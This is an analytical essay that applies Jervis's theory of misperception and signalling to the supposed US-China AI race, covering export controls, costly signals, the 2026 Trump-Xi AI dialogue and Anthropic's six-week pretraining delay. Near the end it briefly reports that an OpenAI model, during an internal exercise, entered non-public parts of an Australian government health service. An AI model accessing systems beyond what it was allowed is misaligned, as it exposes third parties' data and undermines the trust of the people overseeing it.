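Chinese policy documents mostly suggest that China is not racing to superintelligence. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government, but does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a national priority. China's main economic planning body has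 compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. Chan (2026) described a strategy that runs from chips to applications.

The commission's own analyst reached a similar view in *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), which describes widespread adoption as the central organising principle of Chinese AI policy. Luong also notes that English speakers often translate the Chinese term for broadly capable AI as "artificial general intelligence", but Chinese documents do not use it to mean AI that matches human intelligence. An American who finds "AGI" in a translated plan may therefore read an American idea into it. Jervis's Hypothesis 5, about senders and receivers with different concerns in mind, fits this case well.

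A government would leave a secret project out of its published plans, so documents can't settle whether China has one. Spending is harder to hide. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China was $98 billion, still far below the American figure.

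China can't buy all the chips it wants, so its low spending isn't good evidence of modest aims. An observer has trouble telling whether it doesn't want to race or lacks the means, and Luong leaves open whether China chose its approach or was forced into it. Better evidence, which Transformer mentions, is that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. A large state-led AGI project would require such pooling, and American export controls do nothing to prevent it.

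Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, met investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024 and reported no interest there in an AI arms race. He said the Chinese expected to follow a few years behind and win on cost. The blogger Gwern passed this on in a comment that Lovely added to the article. Hsu's account is one traveller's impression from before R1, but given his earlier predictions, he might have been expected to say the opposite.

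The claim does have some support, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Treating their ambitions as Beijing's would be the mistake Jervis describes in Hypothesis 9, which is to see a rival as more coordinated than it is. Beijing could still adopt those ambitions later.

China's open-weight releases are harder to interpret. A state hoping for a decisive lead would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models. But Raleigh (2026), in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, sees the releases as a way to make other countries dependent on China and to spread its censorship. That could be true even if China is not racing to superintelligence.

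### Export controls read two ways

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. None of the writers above applies Jervis's two models of conflict to these controls, but each model fits part of the record.

According to the deterrence model, in which weakness invites aggression, the export controls were a necessary show of firmness. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI, and selling it the chips would have shown it that America would not defend its position. On this view, the Trump administration's decision in late 2025 to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China was a dangerous concession.

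In the spiral model, frightened states arm against each other. On this reading, the controls made China more determined to do without American technology, and Americans took that determination as a sign of hostility. Much of the evidence for this comes from the commission's own 2024 chapter. The commission traced China's technological nationalism partly to a fear of domination by more advanced foreign powers. It cited a State Council statement of March 2023 that foreign "containment" made faster progress towards self-reliance necessary. It also concluded that the controls had helped speed up the development of China's chip industry.

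But the export controls can at most have sped up China's effort to replace foreign chips. China was already investing heavily in chips in 2014, and it set targets for replacing foreign ones in 2015.

Jervis's models also leave out a large part of what export controls do. Unlike a threat, which works by changing the rival's mind, a chip ban limits what the rival can build, whatever it thinks. A hawk could accept that the controls had made China more hostile and still call them a success, because Huawei can make far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

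If China keeps developing its own chips after the H200 decision, it will be hard to tell whether fear or ambition is the reason. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Access to American chips should slow the Chinese programme if fear drives it. But a frightened China might carry on because Washington could cut off the supply again, and an ambitious China would carry on too.

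### One chip, four readings

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how four groups talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1, using US government texts, articles from the Chinese state outlet Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. It identifies the dominant way each group framed the same objects, including the Nvidia chip on which DeepSeek had trained its model. Nvidia had reduced the chip's performance so that the export controls would allow its sale in China.

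| Group | What the chip meant to it |
|---|---|
| US government | a chokepoint that leaks |
| Xinhuanet | a blockade that failed |
| Reddit | Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu | China's continuing dependence on Nvidia's software |

Liu and Widder's findings bear on three of Jervis's hypotheses, although they were not testing them. The findings best fit Hypothesis 11, which holds in part that people blame a rival's unwelcome acts on its motives and overlook their own contribution. A House committee responded to DeepSeek by accusing Nvidia of skirting the controls and asking whether restricted chips had reached China through Singapore. Xinhuanet argued that sanctions had forced Chinese companies to innovate. Both explanations could be partly true. If DeepSeek learned to economise because of scarcity, the committee overlooked an effect of American policy by focusing on leaks. Xinhuanet also had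 a motive for its explanation, which presents a hardship as a success.

Hypothesis 8, that decision-makers exaggerate hostility, has weaker support. Official texts on each side described an opponent with bad intentions, and Xinhuanet wrote of an attempt to "strangle" Chinese industry. The online discussions, by contrast, were mostly about shares and software. Jervis thought that some officials regard suspicion as part of their job, which would help explain the difference. But showing that either side exaggerated the other's hostility requires knowing how hostile the other was, and Washington did mean to hold back Chinese AI. Government statements and state media are also written to persuade, so they may not reveal what leaders believe.

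Hypothesis 12 is that actors assume others understand their intentions. Liu and Widder's comparison can't test this, because it covers how each side read the controls and not how each expected the other to read them. An anecdote in Transformer comes closer. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. The White House had probably not been thinking about those people.

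Some Chinese writers are just as sure of their own side's good intentions. An editorial translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* contrasts runaway American capital with DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Kuiken had given much the same reason for wanting the US government to get it first.

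Liu and Widder also describe a loop in which talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. This resembles a spiral, except that each country can keep it going at home without any response from the other. They conclude that the commentary does not simply describe a race that already exists. Comparing how people talk can't establish that on its own, because doing so would require evidence of what the two governments are building.

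### When suspicion is the cheaper mistake

Jervis accepted that suspicion can be prudent even when it is probably mistaken. A small calculation shows how much depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that China is racing, N the cost to the United States of a needless race, and M the cost of missing a real one. If America races, its expected cost is (1 − p)N, because it wastes N whenever China is not racing. If America holds back, its expected cost is pM. Racing is the cheaper error when

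p > N / (N + M)

In this invented example, M is 100. The threshold is 20/120, or about 17%, if N is 20, and 40/140, or about 29%, if N is 40. Two officials who both put the chance of a Chinese race at 20% could therefore support opposite policies. Holding back has an expected loss of 20 for both of them. Racing has an expected loss of 16 for the official who sets N at 20 and 32 for the one who sets it at 40, so the first would favor racing and the second would favor holding back. More intelligence about China would not explain their disagreement, because they already agree on the chance that China is racing.

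They might also disagree about M, and a lower M raises the threshold for racing. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, because Chinese companies would probably follow closely, as other countries followed America to the atomic bomb.

The formula assigns no harm to a race that really is on. If that harm were 50, the threshold for the official who sets N at 20 would rise from 17% to 29%. If it were 100, as bad as missing the race altogether, racing would never be the less harmful choice. Rendall and colleagues fear something like this, since they think a race could end with humanity losing control of AI.

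The formula also ignores how the rival reacts. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, in which case p depends partly on what Washington does. In the comment on Lovely's article, Gwern added that if the United States won by a year, China would learn that AGI was possible and start an emergency programme, and that nobody had explained what America would do with its lead.

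### Interest and honest uncertainty

One objection to using Jervis here is that the race story may be a sales pitch. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later decided this was just a way to sell the company. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

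However, companies use the story for different purposes. Anthropic has used the rivalry to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Commercial interest also can't explain why people with nothing to sell accept the story so readily. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how widely both parties accept it, and quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator who both spoke of beating China at the same hearing. Jervis's Hypothesis 1 helps to explain this acceptance, since officials who already see China as a determined rival will find the story plausible, so lobbying and misperception can both contribute to it.

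Another objection is that states can become rivals without misperceiving each other. The same chips and models can serve a factory or an army, so even a government that weighed the evidence correctly could not be sure what a rival wanted them for. If the stakes were high enough, it might race on a 20% chance that the purpose was military, and the rival might reason the same way. Kot's 2025 thesis makes an argument of this kind about dual-use technology. Jervis would not have objected, since his security dilemma can arise even when neither side misreads the other.

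Uncertainty can explain why careful people fear a race, but not why some are certain that one is under way. Helberg told Reuters flatly that China was racing, although the published evidence supported at most a suspicion. An unbiased observer should also be able to name something that would change their mind, which Kuiken's assumption about the curtain makes impossible. The sceptics' doubts can at least be turned into predictions, and they would have good reason to reconsider if China began to hide its best models, impose nuclear-style controls on its technology or pool its computing power under the state.

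## Showing restraint: what governments and AI companies can signal

### Signals and indices

A government that isn't racing to superintelligence may want to convince its rival that it isn't. Saying so is not enough, because a government that was racing would say the same. Jervis addressed this problem in his first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which divides the evidence that states give each other into signals and indices.

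A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on convention. Both sides understand it, but a deceptive state can send it as easily as an honest one. In October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene in Korea if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American officials understood the warning but wrongly dismissed it as a bluff.

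An index is behaviour that observers trust as evidence because they think it is hard to fake. At a Soviet air show in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 new long-range bombers flying past, but the Soviets had reportedly sent some of the aircraft round twice. The count helped persuade American intelligence to expect a "bomber gap" that never came.

The trick worked because the observers trusted what they could count. A deceiver that knows which behaviour the other side is watching has a reason to stage it, and once observers realise this, they learn little more from the index than they would from a statement. Indices of AI capability have similar weak points. Analysts can estimate a data centre's power from its rooftop cooling units, for example, but a government that wanted to look weaker could put the units out of sight.

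### Costly signals

Later scholars, many of them using game theory, asked whether a liar would find a signal worth its price. A costly signal is a statement or act that is believed because the sender pays a price for it or for going back on it. James Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997, tying hands and sinking costs, and Kai Quek added two more in 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023):

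- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. A government might state a policy on military AI, or a company might promise to test its models.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, as when a government sets up a licensing system for AI or builds facilities for testing it.
- Installment costs fall due later. A country that agreed to account for the chips in its data centres would have to keep paying for the inspections and records.
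- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of them over time. A company might invest in models whose inner workings are easier to interpret, and earn the money back if customers prefer them.

These categories draw more on Fearon and Quek than on Jervis's signals and indices, and CSET's executive summary does not mention him. Installment costs are probably the most useful for showing restraint, because intentions can change and each new installment is fresh evidence of them. Sunk costs can be harder to interpret, since a large testing facility may also help a country build more capable AI.

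Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassuring a rival is usually harder than threatening one. To be credible, a signal has to harm a dishonest sender, but it doesn't have to harm an honest one. A state that is ready to fight can often show this with little sacrifice. The main ways of showing peaceful intentions, however, usually leave even an honest state more exposed. A country that let foreign inspectors into its data centres, for example, might give away secrets even if its intentions were peaceful.

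An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that Washington is sincerely holding back at 30%. If a sincere government would send a certain signal with probability h, and a racing one with probability d, Beijing's estimate after seeing the signal should be

0.3h / (0.3h + 0.7d)

Suppose an observer starts with a 30% estimate that a rival government is sincere about restraint. A promise is easy to make, so perhaps 90% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would make it, and hearing it would raise the estimate only to 33%. Perhaps 60% of sincere governments but only 10% of insincere ones would accept inspections, so a rival's acceptance would raise the estimate to 72%. But if the risk to secrets put off most sincere governments too, and only 20% of them accepted, the same inspections would raise it only to 46%.

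Yoder adds that a rising state has a special reason to look cooperative while it is still weak. This supports the hawks' worry about what China might do later. Beijing could distrust American restraint for the same reason if it expects AI to make the United States even stronger.

Restraint in AI is especially hard to prove. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, gives two reasons: the same system can serve harmless and harmful purposes, and the evidence needed to prove restraint may expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Brundage, who does not mention Jervis, suggested using neutral auditors who could confirm a claim without passing on all the evidence, and paying whistleblowers who expose false claims. He was encouraged by the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists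 tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. But those scientists knew what they were trying to detect, and AI has no equally clear event to look for.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Malay Mail (2026) noted that little further cooperation followed. The AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 were a mismatch, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

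Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, but *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used only "artificial intelligence".

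"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. An American who didn't know this might think Beijing had agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense, and take that as a sign that China was planning to build it. Signals in Jervis's sense depend on a shared convention, and the two governments had not publicly agreed on a name for what they were discussing.

A more serious gap in the incident channel is that the White House had not defined an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that, without shared criteria,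 one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A hotline is most useful when both sides can recognise the emergency, which limits the comparison some people have made between the channel and the Cold War "red telephone" (reported by Berkowitz, 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The governments may also want different outcomes from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing could therefore see the talks as a first step towards rules that Washington has already rejected.

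Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first described the pledge as covering "any military decisions", and then "major military actions". An automatic system that shot down a single drone might break the first version but not the second.

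Bessent's account came only from the U.S. side. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, which is compatible with the pledge but much vaguer. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

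Each government can easily check whether the other attends the dialogue, but attendance reveals little about intentions. Either could also test whether someone answers the incident channel, but it couldn't be sure that the other was reporting every incident. A government caught withholding a report could say the incident had not been serious enough to require one. The military pledge is the hardest to check. A weapon that waits for a human order may look the same from outside as one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software later.

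China could check American chip restrictions much more easily. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Those companies would discover the change as soon as they tried to buy or rent. The restrictions also cost American companies sales, so by the logic of costly signals they gave Beijing more information about American intentions than the pledge did.

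Bessent insisted that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition". A government can sincerely want both to hold back a rival's industry and to avoid an accidental war. But Yoder lists this kind of ambiguity as another obstacle to reassurance, because the rival can't easily tell which concern motivates a given act.

Even promises that are easy to make can be useful where neither side gains by lying. The US and Chinese governments would presumably both want an early warning if an AI system were attacking computers in both countries. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue similarly in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States can benefit from cooperating to contain such incidents without trusting China or slowing down.

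### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, that no incident had prompted it, and that smaller-scale research would continue.

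Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. One likely reason the postponement is shorter than the delay is that other companies have kept going.

This forecast covers how much time the delay provides, not whether the delay is a believable signal. To judge that, an observer needs to know what Anthropic gave up and whether a company bent on racing would have given up as much. Most estimates put American models four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be about 15% to 35% of that lead, which is a substantial sacrifice if Anthropic can't make up the time later. But the United States loses very little from the delay while Anthropic's American competitors carry on. An observer in Beijing could reasonably treat the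 delay as some evidence about Anthropic's intentions and almost none about Washington's.

The observer would also have trouble confirming that the delay was real. A data centre that isn't pretraining a large model can still use its chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments, so satellite photographs would show little. A later release date would fit the announcement, but also a shortage of chips or a technical problem. In CSET's terms, the announcement mainly ties Anthropic's hands, since Amodei would be badly embarrassed if an employee revealed that pretraining had started on time. That gives Beijing some reason to believe him, provided it thinks that American employees would speak up and that journalists would report it.

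Anthropic's other conduct would probably count against it, because the company has campaigned for tighter chip controls and accused Moonshot of distillation. Someone who already saw Anthropic as an opponent might suspect it of trying to persuade Chinese companies to slow down, and Jervis would not necessarily have called that suspicion irrational.

No Chinese official appeared to have responded publicly by 5 December. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had called for talks on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. People who saw an offer of talks as a sign of weakness could see the delay the same way and conclude that China should press on.

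Restraint can also fail to spread among companies in the same country. In 2022 Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot, partly to avoid speeding up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the competition sped up anyway.

### Companies and a theory about states

Jervis wrote about states, which controlled the armies and missiles that their rivals misjudged. In AI, however, companies hold most of the capabilities that matter. They decide when to train and release models, announce those decisions themselves, and have to guess what their competitors will do.

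Zhang and Du argue that AI companies and governments are both in a prisoner's dilemma, since each fears that slowing down would let others catch up or pull ahead. But that fear is also compatible with a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too. Reassurance could change the outcome of a stag hunt, but even perfect reassurance would change nothing in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Anthropic's delay could therefore influence a competitor that would prefer a slower pace, but not one that would race regardless.

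Companies in the same country also share a government that can bind them, which states do not. Congress could require Anthropic and OpenAI to follow the same rule, so neither would have to rely on the other's goodwill. No government has that power over both Anthropic and DeepSeek. Jervis's security dilemma therefore fits competition between American and Chinese AI companies better than competition among American ones.

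Jervis's Hypothesis 9, that people see a rival as more coordinated than it is, suggests that Beijing may mistake Anthropic's delay for American policy. In the two weeks before 30 November, Washington tightened the chip restrictions and Bessent announced the military pledge. A Chinese official looking for a plan could conclude that the United States meant to hold China back, reassure it, and then invite it to slow down. Yet ten days before Anthropic's announcement, Bessent had said that American AI companies needed to maintain their lead, which hardly suggests that the government and the company were working together.

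Hypothesis 9 is consistent with governments sometimes controlling what companies do. Washington decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and Beijing has great power over its own companies. An observer therefore has to find out who made each decision. CSET points out that matching messages from governments and companies can make a commitment more credible. A training delay supported by Anthropic, its competitors and Washington would be a much stronger signal than one company's announcement, and Beijing would be right to see it as coordinated.

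Jervis warned that findings about individuals should be applied to organisations only with care. The playing-card experiment tested what individuals saw, whereas a company's view of a competitor may emerge from arguments among executives, researchers and investors, some of whom would profit from a particular answer. Jervis's hypotheses may describe how Amodei or the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu sees a rival, but extending them to Anthropic or DeepSeek requires evidence about who made the decision and what they believed.

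Some AI incidents involve no human intention. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have suspected American espionage. Jervis's theory could help explain that suspicion, but not why the model entered those parts of the service.

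Observers may judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, which names Jervis among the theorists of signalling, cites research on how national security experts respond to accidents in a crisis. The experts seemed more inclined to escalate when an AI-directed system made the error than when a human did, perhaps to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. If so, a pledge to keep humans involved could reduce the danger of escalation, but only if the other side believed it.

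Better signals would not remove the danger posed by AI systems themselves. Two governments could understand each other's intentions perfectly and still build a system that neither could control. Reassurance would help if fear of the other side kept them from taking more care, but not if both had underestimated the danger.
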